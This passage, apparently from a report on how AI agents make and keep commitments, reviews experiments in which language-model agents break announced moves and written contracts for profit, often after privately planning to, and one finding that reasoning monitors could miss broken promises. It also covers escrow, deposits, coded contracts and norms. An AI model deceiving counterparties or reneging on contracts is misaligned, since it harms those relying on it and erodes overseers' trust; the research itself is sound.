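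Another difference is that the person most likely to tell S to stop is a manager at the translation company. He has the authority to direct S but cannot release his company from its commitment to the retailer. If S obeys, its ledger should show that the company has stopped the work but still owes it. None of the four statuses in the experiment conveys both facts, though "on hold" comes closest. S should also warn B, but the episodes did not test whether a model would.

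Dealings between agents have one advantage over office chat because software can control who changes the ledger. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes research agents with a shared task list that only the coordinating agent may edit. S and B have no common coordinator, but their marketplace could keep the ledger and accept a release only from B's account. A "don't bother" from another agent would then leave the commitment open.

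The marketplace could also refuse a delivery after a release, much as the services in Santos-Grueiro's experiments blocked unauthorised changes by rechecking authority at the moment of the change. It has no equivalent check for an agent that stops working on a promise it still owes. An accurate ledger doesn't guarantee correct behaviour either. Llama recorded 97% of valid releases in its own ledger but still carried out the promise in 24% of the runs where it should have stopped.

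## Whether agents keep their word when breaking it pays

An agent with a perfect ledger may still decide not to deliver. Once B has paid the $200 in advance, S's side ends with $80 if S does the work and $200 if it doesn't. Suppose this is the only order, nobody can trace the translation company, and S cares only about profit. S would then write "We will deliver by Friday" whether or not it intended to deliver, so the message is cheap talk. A buyer that understands this won't pay in advance, so S's side earns nothing instead of $80 and the retailer doesn't get its descriptions.

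Language models may not behave like this imagined S, since they learned from text in which people often keep promises even when doing so leaves them worse off. In three studies from 2026, models could gain by breaking their word.

### Announcements in one-shot games

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on six standard games from economics. Each model read the rules, the move it had "publicly announced" and the moves the other players had announced, then chose its real move in private. Each game had one round, with no penalty for making a different move from the one announced.

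In one of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, friends split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. With five diners, one who switches to the expensive dish gains $5 of enjoyment and pays only $1.20 of the extra $6. So everyone has a reason to order it, but if everyone does, each gets a net benefit of $2, compared with $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish.

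On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures aren't rates of cheating, because they count every departure, even a harmless one. The researchers wrote the announcements themselves and covered every possible combination, including foolish ones. In a game called Weakest Link, for example, each player earns $3 for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus $2 for each unit of their own. A model that has announced an effort of 5 when another player has announced 2 would lose $4 by keeping its word. If it dropped to 2, it would earn $2 without costing anyone else money.

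The total also depends on how many moves a game allows. In the public goods game, each player can put up to five tokens into a shared pool but always earns most by putting in none. A player that always put in none would match its assigned announcement only when that announcement was zero, or one time in six. It would therefore score 83%, the same as GPT-5.

The researchers also sorted the departures by who gained, assuming that the other players did what they had announced.

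| Kind of departure | Effect on the agent | Effect on the group | How often models took the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | 73% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | 38% |
| Altruistic | Doesn't gain | Better off | 28% |
| Sabotaging | Doesn't gain | No better off | 19% |

Models took gains at other players' expense about half as often as gains that hurt nobody, though the models differed a great deal. In the public goods game, GPT-5 took almost every chance to gain at the group's expense and Qwen3-30B took none. Qwen3-30B may have been sticking to its announcements out of inertia rather than honesty. In about 80% of its decisions in Weakest Link, it did what it had announced even though a change would have helped it and hurt nobody.

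Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements for awareness of breaking a promise. For most models, the majority of ratings were low, typically because the reasoning left out the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the change. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly pursuing payoffs without reflecting on the promise. If so, a monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for talk of deception could miss most broken promises. But the prompt asked only for "brief reasoning", and the models had not made the announcements themselves, so they had less need to justify departing from them.

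### Ten rounds with a private plan

In a companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, announced a move after seeing any earlier announcements, and then chose its real move in private. Afterwards the agents saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness, and these ratings went into the next round's plan.

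The table shows how often agents broke their announcements when all five ran on the same model.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma: diners split the bill | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar: the bar is fun only if under half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons: overfishing leaves everyone with nothing | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma: someone must bear a cost or all lose | 29% | 62% | 66% |
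| Public goods: players share a common pool | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link: the lowest effort sets the reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |

The 0% and 98.6% that Shi and colleagues attribute to the same model come from different models, Claude and Llama. Each model's own range is still wide, partly because the games differ in how much an agent can gain by breaking its announcement. In Weakest Link, an agent gains nothing by doing less than it announced if everyone else has announced full effort and means it. Claude kept its word every time in that game and gave up no payoff by doing so.

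Agents can break their word at a high rate without cheating anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so their groups earned almost the full $3 each. GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned $2.

A low rate of broken announcements also doesn't mean that agents cooperated. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude's rate fell from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second because it kept ordering the expensive dish but began to say so. In the public goods game, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, while contributing almost nothing. Claude's rate in that game fell from 100% to 8%, but its average contribution also rose, from nothing to about two tokens out of five. Even an honest refusal would be useful to B, because B could then look for another supplier.

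Where agents broke their word most often, they had usually planned in private to do so. In the Diner's Dilemma, this was true of more than 90% of the announcements that GPT-5.2 and Llama broke. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 had planned to break only 4.5% of the announcements it broke, and mostly changed its decision after hearing the other agents.

These explicit plans seem to conflict with the low awareness in the one-shot games, but the prompts may account for the difference. In the planning prompt, the agent had to state separately what it would do and what it would say, which hints that the two might differ. As Shi and colleagues acknowledge, a written plan may also not reflect how the model reached its decision.

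### When models read announcements differently

In mixed groups, some agents earned far less than others. A single Llama agent playing the Diner's Dilemma with four Claude agents earned an average of $0.02 a round, while each Claude agent earned $2.62. With four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned $0.82 to their $2.37. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, as if it expected them to keep their word. The others ordered the expensive dish whatever anyone had announced.

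The gap appeared in the first round, before the agents had any record of each other's behavior, and lasted all ten rounds, even though they could see who had ordered what. Llama did even worse when it announced last, earning $0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and losing $0.10 among Claude agents. Hearing the other announcements first didn't protect it because it treated them as true.

Groups of Claude and GPT-5.2 agents had no such gap. Everyone ordered the expensive dish and earned $2, and by the fourth round they all truthfully announced that they would order it. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but their earnings stayed the same.

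When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents came out $2.85 ahead, which fits this account badly. The losses also depend on the game, because in the Diner's Dilemma one agent's restraint directly cuts another's bill. In the public goods game, the gap never exceeded 0.45. A sale is more like the Diner's Dilemma. If the seller, S, starts work because the buyer, B, has said it will pay on Tuesday, and B's model treats such statements as provisional, S is exposed to the same kind of loss as the Llama agents.

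### An eleven-week contract

These games had announcements but no contract. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation called ContractSim that is closer to the translation sale. A customer and a caterer negotiate a contract in ordinary English, then carry it out over 11 weeks, alternating between six payment weeks and five production weeks. In the harder versions, ingredient prices vary at random, stock spoils and orders arrive short. After signing, the parties can't talk, renegotiate or get refunds, and no software enforces the contract.

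Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but many of the contracts were poor. In one of the two most unpredictable versions, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides. None of the contracts had a clause for what would happen if something went wrong, like S's $50 credit.

To test performance separately, the researchers wrote 180 contracts and had each model carry them out, as customer and as supplier, against programmed counterparties. Including games between the programs, there were 4,860 games. The most important program, the *rational conditional complier*, follows the most profitable course of action that has at least a 95% chance of satisfying the contract, for as long as the other party complies. Once it detects a violation, it does whatever is most profitable against a party that contributes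 nothing, which here means that it stops paying or delivering. In S's place, it would translate the descriptions as cheaply as the contract allowed and stop work if B missed an instalment.

The same program was also the baseline for judging the models. It is a fair standard because it never requires an agent to keep serving a counterparty that cheats. The table shows how often each model was the first to violate the contract when paired with a conditional complier, and how its average payoff compared with the baseline's in the same role.

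| Model and role | Violated first | Deliberate, among violations classified | Payoff compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, customer | 90% | 95% | $22 higher |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, customer | 44% | 96% | $12 higher |
| Claude Opus 5, customer | 27% | 90% | $3 higher |
| Claude Opus 5, supplier | 42% | 89% | $5 higher |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, supplier | 29% | 50% | $6 higher |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, supplier | 16% | 28% | $8 lower |

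The baseline never broke the agreement first as a customer, and did so in 3% of games as a supplier. GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived, when the caterer had nothing left to withhold in return. B would have the same opportunity on Friday night if it paid after delivery. In one game, Claude as supplier stopped delivering because the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. S would face the same choice if its costs rose to $230.

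The figures for deliberate violations are preliminary. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels in a single pass, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's violations as a customer came with no usable reasoning. Most of Gemini's violations as a supplier were planning failures, in which it meant to comply but ran out of ingredients or cash.

The difficulty of the contracts doesn't explain the violations. In the unpredictable versions, the models violated contracts about as often when a careful supplier had a 95% chance of fulfilling them as when it had a 55% chance. Clauses that let the supplier substitute dishes or make up a shortfall later didn't reduce violations either. The models also couldn't have learned to break contracts from other agents, as happens in some groups, because their counterparties complied until the model broke the contract. The models could also recognise when a counterparty was cheating.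 When it did nothing from the start, they nearly always stopped complying, although Claude as supplier lost about $20 first.

### What one added sentence changed

ContractSim's prompts told the agent to perform the contract while maximising its profit or utility. The researchers then tried adding an instruction not to violate the contract first and to plan ahead so that the agent would not have to. Another version said that the game was repeated and that the agent might lose future contracts if it violated this one. Prompts of these kinds cut first violations to between 2.8% and 13.1%. An instruction only to plan ahead and consider several outcomes made no significant difference.

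Keeping the contract lowered the models' payoffs. With both additions, their payoffs as customers fell towards the baseline's, so they lost roughly what they had been gaining from violations. As suppliers they ended well below the baseline, which suggests that they complied less efficiently than the program did. A company that told S to keep its word might therefore lose the gains from cheating and also spend more than necessary to comply.

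The sentence about a repeated game only described an incentive, because there were no later contracts to lose. Sajja and colleagues also work out when real repetition would make compliance pay. Let T be a party's payoff from violating while the other complies, R its payoff when both comply, and P its payoff when both violate. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the party values the next contract relative to this one. Compliance then pays if

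δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

For S, T is $200, R is $80 and P is $0, so δ must be at least 0.6. This means S's side must value a dollar from the next order at 60 cents or more today. The proof assumes that the dealings have no fixed end, that every violation is discovered, and that the victim never cooperates with the violator again. The last assumption fails if a supplier can return under a new name.

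Sajja and colleagues also argue that compliance can be rational in a single deal. Suppose B could see S's plan before paying. S would lose the order if it planned to keep the money and do nothing, but would earn $80 if it planned to deliver. S therefore does best by planning to deliver, provided it can stick to that plan even when a better option appears later. This is a good reason to want an agent that can stick to its plans, but B usually can't see S's plan. In the repeated games, agents often announced one thing after privately planning another.

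### Were the agents only following orders?

The agents in all three studies were told to maximise their payoff. In the games, they weren't told to keep to their announcements, so one could argue that the models followed their instructions, and that a poker player who bluffs isn't a liar. This is a good defence for the games but a weaker one for ContractSim, where the agents had a contract and an instruction to perform it, which conflicted with the instruction to maximise their payoff. Instructions alone can't explain why, under the same customer prompt, Claude violated first in 27% of games and GPT-5.6 Sol in 90%.

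A fixed trait of each model can't explain it either. Claude committed the first violation less often than the other two models when it was a customer, but more often than either when it was a supplier. There is some evidence that models have such traits within a single setting. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), another study of a public goods game, Qwen broke 13.3% of its 143 explicit promises, about ten times the rate of any other model. Grok contributed little but hardly ever deceived anyone. Even Qwen's rate is lower than any model's in the ten-round public goods game, where Claude's was the lowest at 20%, possibly because agents there had to announce an exact contribution in every round.

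Small changes in presentation matter too. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) kept an agent's goal of maximising its payoff fixed and changed only the layout of its character description. Agents cooperated least when the description was a table. Sajja and colleagues retold one of their catering scenarios as hotel cleaning and as AI hosting, with the same structure but larger sums. Claude's rate of violating first, averaged over both roles and all counterparties, rose from 32% in catering to 57% in AI hosting, although they call the results qualitatively consistent.

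Whether an agent breaks its word therefore depends on its incentives and on how its instructions rank profit against keeping promises. Models differ mainly in what they do when the instructions don't specify that ranking. Percentages from one experiment are a poor guide to results in another, and Shi and colleagues warn against using theirs as estimates for deployed systems.

All three studies kept the instruction to maximise. They show that models mostly keep a contract when told to, but they don't show what a model would do if it were simply asked to carry out the contract, without the instruction to maximise. Anthropic's office market doesn't show this either, because people rather than agents handed over the goods. Agents at work may behave better than those in the experiments, since their instructions may mention company policy and their customers can sue.

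But many companies will give their agents an instruction like "maximise profit". A human salesperson would assume that this didn't permit taking a customer's money and delivering nothing. The models in ContractSim often did not apply that limit, even when they were given a contract. The retailer can't add the missing sentence, because the translation company writes S's prompt. If the company leaves the sentence out and S keeps the advance without doing the work, the company is $120 better off, at least until the retailer tries to recover the money.

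## Making commitments credible

The retailer can't rewrite S's instructions, but it can insist on terms that make it impossible or unprofitable for S to keep the money without doing any work. Such terms are a commitment device. S's side may want one as much as the retailer does, because a buyer that expects to lose its money won't place the order.

### Regimentation, sanction, reputation and repeated dealing

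Regimentation means designing a system so that nobody can violate a commitment. A sanction leaves the violation possible but penalizes it. Reputation works through other buyers, who learn what the seller did, and repeated dealing works through the original buyer's later orders. The mechanisms require someone to know different things about the parties.

| Mechanism | In the translation sale | What somebody has to know |
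|---|---|---|
| Regimentation | The marketplace holds B's $200 and pays it out only on delivery | Whether the descriptions have arrived |
| Sanction | S's side loses a deposit if S doesn't deliver | Whether S delivered, and how much its side could gain by not delivering |
| Reputation | Later buyers see that S failed B and go elsewhere | What this supplier did in earlier sales to other buyers |
| Repeated dealing | B stops ordering from S | What S did in its earlier sales to B, and how much its side values future orders |

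In escrow, a third party holds a payment until some condition is met. With the $200 in escrow, S's side can't get the money without delivering, and the marketplace doesn't need to know who owns S or what S's model is like. But escrow regiments only the payment. It can't make S translate, and S may still drop the job on Wednesday for the one that pays $300. Escrow also creates a new risk for S. If the money is released only when B confirms delivery, B can take the descriptions and not confirm, leaving S's side unpaid.

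In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) similarly distinguish devices that cryptography makes reliable by design from "optimistic" ones, which monitor the parties and penalise violations. Most of these researchers work for blockchain organisations, so they have an interest in cryptographic devices, but they acknowledge that most systems in use were optimistic because cryptographic ones were complex and slow.

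### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose B pays in advance and has no practical way to recover the $200. S's side then gains $120 by not delivering. The marketplace asks it for a $150 deposit, which it gets back if S delivers. If the marketplace catches 90% of violations, a violation costs S's side 0.9 × $150 = $135 on average, so delivering is $15 better. If it catches only 70%, the average cost is $105, and not delivering is $15 better. In general, a deposit D deters a violation that gains G, and that the marketplace catches with probability p, if

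p × D > G.

At 70%, the deposit would therefore have to be more than about $171.

The marketplace can also make the opposite mistake and keep the deposit of a supplier that did deliver. If this happens with probability q, the condition becomes (p − q) × D > G. With p at 90% and q at 10%, the $150 deposit costs a violator an average of $120 more than it costs an honest supplier, which cancels the gain. The honest supplier also loses an average of $15 from its $80 profit.

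A deposit that is large enough on Monday may be too small by Wednesday. If S keeps B's $200 and takes the $300 job instead, its side ends up with $380 rather than $80, and the marketplace would need a deposit of more than $333 to deter this at 90%. Sun and colleagues warn that penalties fail this way when a rare opportunity pays far more than usual, and cite incidents in which such an imbalance led to a loss of $20 million. If the marketplace also holds B's payment in escrow, switching jobs gains S's side only $100, and a $150 deposit is enough again.

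These calculations hold only if S's side responds to money. The deposit won't deter an S that forgets the job, though the marketplace can still give the forfeited deposit to the retailer.

### Formal contracts between learning agents

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, study sanctions among agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They start from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Under their contract, a player who defects must transfer 1.5 units of reward to the other. If both defect, the transfers cancel out.

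| A player's choice | Reward if the other cooperates | Reward if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | −1 | −3 |
| Defect, no contract | 0 | −2 |
| Cooperate, with contract | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect, with contract | −1.5 | −2 |

Under the contract, cooperating is better in both columns. Selfish players will also sign it, since each expects −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

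Such a contract changes agents' rewards but leaves them free to take any action. Christoffersen and colleagues contrast this with contracts that force an agent to take a particular action. In one of their test games, agents eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean, but they earn nothing for cleaning it. No selfish agent would agree to be forced to be the cleaner, but an agent will clean if another pays it for each piece of waste it removes.

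If the agents can see everything that happens and have a rich enough choice of contracts, rational play provably always leads to the highest possible total reward. There must be a way to identify who deviated, either by tracking every action or by inferring it from the outcome. Every payment must also be collected, which the software in these games does automatically. The agent that proposes the contract offers the others just enough to make signing no worse than refusing, and keeps the whole gain for itself. The guarantee of the highest total reward can fail if two agents can make proposals.

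### When future orders are enough

S's side may deliver without a deposit if it expects more business from B. The threshold of 0.6 from the calculation for repeated contracts also applies if δ is the chance that each order leads to another, so S's side must expect at least 2.5 orders on average, including the current one.

The calculation fails if the translation company can come back under another name. Suppose a new account costs F dollars and wins orders as easily as the old one. Cheating then costs the company only F, so if F is below $120, it does best by cheating on every order, no matter how many future orders it expects. A marketplace could charge at least $120 for an account or pay new suppliers only after delivery, but both measures also burden honest newcomers. Reputation has the same weakness. Sun and colleagues note that software agents are more prone than people to Sybil attacks,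 in which one party poses as many. A supplier with fifty accounts could also buy from itself and leave good reviews. A deposit works even for an anonymous account, because the marketplace already has the money.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several mechanisms using six language models told to maximise their own points. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games in every combination. In the repeated and reputation versions, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved on average.

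| Mechanism | Gain achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| Reputation: agents see a new partner's record | 32% |
| Reputation: agents also see the records of that partner's partners | 23% |
| Mediator: agents may let a third party with a published plan choose for them | 70% |
| Contract: agents agree on payments that depend on their actions | 80% |

In theory, each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation. Reputation did worst partly because the models used it badly. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. Weaker models also lowered the averages. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models scored best, repeated play, mediators and contracts all came close to 100%, but they couldn't run this simulation for reputation. For a first sale between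 strangers, then, B would be wiser to ask for escrow or a deposit than to rely on S's star rating.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tests contracts in a game called CT-Bench. Two agents cross a four-by-four board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so each often needs the other's chips. An agent that reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left. Otherwise it scores nothing. The agents can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but can then refuse to pay.

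Six models played on 80 boards, each against a copy of itself. Without contracts, they broke 32% of these promises on average, with rates ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. The figures include promises that an agent no longer had the chips to keep.

In another version, the agents first negotiated a contract. A separate model turned their agreement into a list of squares and who would pay for each, and both agents had to approve it. The software transferred the chips automatically, which is a form of regimentation. An agent that had run out of chips lost its whole score, which is a sanction. With these coded contracts, the agents' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. They still broke 29% of the promises they made outside the contract, so the contracts seem to have helped by making agents rely less on promises rather than by making them more honest. On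 boards where only one agent needed help, that agent's score rose by 68%, while the stronger agent's score did not rise significantly.

Natural-language contracts did worse than no contract. On boards where each agent needed the other, both finished in 79% of games with coded contracts, 61% with none and 46% with natural-language ones. A natural-language contract was the record of the negotiation, which a judge model reread at every move to decide whether the contract covered that move. The judge was wrong on only three of the 1,155 moves it approved, so its errors don't explain the result. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per agent, so a difference in generosity doesn't explain it either. Each agent needed two chips from the other, so they still had to make further deals, and agents with natural-language contracts accepted only half as many of these deals as agents with coded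 ones.

The paper's explanation is that agents relied too much on the natural-language contract. When these agents turned down a deal, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for agents with coded contracts. This is plausible, but a model's stated reason may not be its real one. A short list also makes it easier to see which squares are missing, and only agents with coded contracts had to check such a list before signing. S and B might get much of the benefit by ending their chat with "1,000 descriptions, Friday, $200" and both confirming it.

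The models date from 2025, they were instructed to be selfish, and five of the six played each board only once per type of contract. Because each model played against a copy of itself, the results also don't show what happens when a reliable agent meets an unreliable one. In a smaller test on boards where each agent needed the other, GPT-4.1 played Qwen-3-30B, which kept only 6 of its 102 promises when it moved first. Without a contract, GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2 points or less whoever moved first. With a coded contract, it averaged 54 when it moved first and 48.5 when it moved second. Protection from an unreliable partner matters more to the retailer than a modest gain between two copies of the same model.

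### Programs that read each other

A program can give others a copy of the code that will determine its actions, whereas a human supplier can describe her intentions but has nothing equivalent to hand over. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. The two programs are in *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

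The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, without a deposit or the prospect of future rounds. Neither player gains by switching to a program that defects, because the other player's copy would then defect too. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a harmless comment to one copy's code ends the cooperation.

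*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) removes the need for identical code. A program called FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't, so a defector can't exploit it. Two FairBots might seem stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains how Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. Let P be the statement that both cooperate, and let □P mean that P is provable. The theorem says

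□(□P → P) → □P.

If P had a proof, both FairBots would find it and cooperate, which would make P true. This reasoning proves "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, P is then provable, so both programs find the proof and cooperate. In the translation sale, B would pay in advance once it had proved that S's program delivers to buyers that pay.

Real programs are harder to read. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament that allowed any kind of program and gave the programs each other's code. The top three ignored the code and played at random. Language models are harder still, because B can't look up what S will do on Friday in S's weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation to be practical, and that quite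 different weights can produce the same behaviour. S's behaviour also depends on its instructions and memory, which the translation company could change after B had inspected them.

A far more powerful system might be able to judge S on B's behalf. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses an arbitrator of this kind, which several AI systems could build together so that none could secretly bias it. It argues that superior intelligence probably would not be enough, since no human could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain. Running the arbitrator might also take more resources than the deals it made possible were worth.

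Agents could instead write short programs to act for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right up to 88% of the time, and 84% when the names in the code were scrambled. Newer models may do better, but B would also face code written to mislead it. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told agents to use deception where it helped, some wrote programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead the other player.

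In Glass, players publish their strategies in plain English instead of code. A language model reads both texts and decides whether one player shares a sum of money with the other. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters scored better than those that always shared or always took. This method tolerates rewording, but the model can misjudge a cooperative strategy. More importantly for the retailer, the tournament's model applied each strategy, so no player could publish one and follow another. But if the translation company published a fair-sounding policy for S, the policy would be cheap talk unless something made S follow it.

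Cryptography can help make a commitment credible by proving that a particular model produced a particular output. In 2023, Sun and colleagues reported that producing such a proof took 10 to 20 times as long as running the model normally, for models no larger than GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. Even a fast proof would show only that a company had run the model it said it would run. Anyone relying on the commitment would still have to guess what that model would do.

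### What the code can't see

An escrow program can count 1,000 files, but it can't easily check whether the translations in them are good. If it pays for any 1,000 files, S can send nonsense and collect the $200. If it relies on a report from B, B can lie, and if it relies on an inspector, S's side can offer the inspector a bribe. Sun and colleagues regard this as a separate problem from credibility, because the program may follow its rules exactly and still act on false information.

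Contracts also leave things out. Suppose B's server is down all Friday and S can't upload the finished work. A program that checks only whether the files arrived by midnight will take S's deposit. The parties could add a clause about server failures, but they won't think of everything. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* acknowledges that coded contracts may do less well where people can't foresee every outcome. Someone will sometimes have to overrule the program, and the easier that is, the less the program guarantees.

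### Threats, races and collusion

The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that the ability to make credible commitments also makes threats more effective. Suppose B threatens to post a hundred bad reviews unless S cuts its price. S might reasonably ignore the threat, since B would gain nothing by posting them once S had refused. But if B can show that a program will post them automatically, S has a reason to give in.

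Even ordinary bargaining can turn into a race to commit first. Suppose the descriptions are worth $300 to the retailer and cost S's side $120, so any price in between benefits both. If B first proves that its software can't pay more than $125, S does best to accept a $5 profit. The positions reverse if S first proves that it can't accept less than $295. If both make these commitments before hearing from each other, there is no sale, and they lose the $180 they could have shared. Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete for the first move, for instance by flooding the network so that a rival's commitment doesn't get through. Making commitments cheaper and faster wouldn't prevent these problems.

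Two agents can also use a commitment device against everyone else. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the mechanisms they tested could support collusion. For example, S and a rival supplier could each deposit $1,000, and whichever first charged less than $400 for a job like B's would forfeit its deposit. The deposits would hold them to that agreement as firmly as $150 holds S to a delivery date. A court would refuse to enforce a price-fixing deal, but an escrow program would pay out unless its operator had recognised the deal and blocked it.

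## Obligations that agents did not choose

Two suppliers that fix prices break competition law even though neither promised to obey it. Likewise, S's obligation to delete a customer's texts after delivery comes from the marketplace's rules, not from anything S offered. An obligation may also have no particular creditor. If the marketplace bans fake listings, a supplier that posts one violates the ban even if no buyer sees the listing, and no buyer could release the supplier from the ban.

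The translation company accepted the marketplace's rules when it registered, so S's obligations under the rules in force that day can be understood as commitments to the marketplace. This explanation doesn't cover a rule that the marketplace adds in March, unless the company agreed in advance to whatever the marketplace might decide, and it doesn't cover competition law at all.

### How to write down a norm

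Research on normative multi-agent systems studies groups of software agents that have rules they did not choose. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2007) uses a dictionary's definition of a norm as "a principle of right action binding upon the members of a group". In the systems it describes, the norms are written down, agents can decide whether to follow them, and other rules determine how far agents may change them.

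Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum, in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, propose a standard form. A norm obliges, permits or forbids a particular kind of agent to do something, and it can have a condition and a deadline. One of their examples requires whoever allocates donated organs to assign a heart to a recipient within six hours of its removal. They also want each norm to come with a plan for violations, which includes sanctions and steps to repair the damage. The deletion rule might look like this:

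| Part | Deletion rule |
|---|---|
| Type | Obligation |
| Addressee | Any supplier agent |
| Condition | The agent has delivered a translation |
| Required act | Delete the customer's texts |
| Deadline | 24 hours after delivery |
| Sanction | A $100 fine |
| Repair | The marketplace warns the customer and has an inspector confirm the deletion |

In their notation, the first five lines become

OBLIGED((supplier DO delete(texts)) BEFORE (time(done(delivery)) + 24 hours)).

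The marketplace can easily tell when the 24 hours are up. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues suggest a clock that sends a signal when a deadline passes, so that the enforcing agents don't have to check every second. But the marketplace can't see whether the translation company has kept a copy on its own computers. For acts that an institution can't observe, Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues recommend looking for observable signs of a violation. The marketplace could, for example, plant an invented product name in some texts and watch for it to appear elsewhere. If a check is possible but takes a lot of resources, they suggest running it overnight, or at random as airports do with passengers. People would handle checks that need human judgement, such as whether a translation is accurate.

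### Why a system has to represent violations

Designers can sometimes make it impossible for agents to break the rules, an approach called regimentation. ISLANDER, an early framework for electronic institutions such as auction houses, puts a program called a governor between each agent and all the other participants. The governor blocks any message that the rules don't allow at that point. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) describes agents' inability to violate norms as the key feature of ISLANDER.

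This is convincing for forbidden messages but less so for required acts. A governor can stop a bidder from speaking out of turn, but it can't make the winner of an auction pay. It can only keep a list of what the winner still has to do. Vázquez-Salceda et al. point out that preventing unwanted behaviour requires full control over the agent. Another company runs S, and the marketplace can't fully control it or inspect its internal workings.

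If a violation can happen, the software needs a way to represent it. Boella and colleagues quote the computer scientists Meyer and Wieringa, who complained that specifications often just ruled out illegal behaviour, although designers need to specify what should happen when it occurs. Software with no record that S is late can't fine S, warn B or offer the job to another supplier. Some violations may be useful. If a customer finds a mistake the day after delivery, S may need to keep the texts past the deadline to correct it.

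### A duty that begins with a violation

Suppose the marketplace requires suppliers to deliver on time, and requires late suppliers to send the buyer a notice. Suppliers that are on time should not send one, since it would confuse the buyer. S then misses its Friday deadline. Philosophers call the duty to send the notice a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only if S has failed in another duty.

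Such duties have been a problem for deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, since the philosopher Roderick Chisholm wrote about them in 1963. In Standard Deontic Logic, the simplest version, O means "it ought to be the case that". Let d mean that S delivers on time and n that S sends a notice of lateness.

1. S ought to deliver on time: Od.
2. It ought to be that if S delivers on time, it sends no notice: O(d → ¬n).
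3. If S doesn't deliver on time, it ought to send a notice: ¬d → On.
4. S doesn't deliver on time: ¬d.

These four statements seem reasonable, but they contradict each other in Standard Deontic Logic. The first two imply O¬n, that S ought not to send a notice, while the last two imply On, that it ought to. These conflict because the logic has an axiom that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

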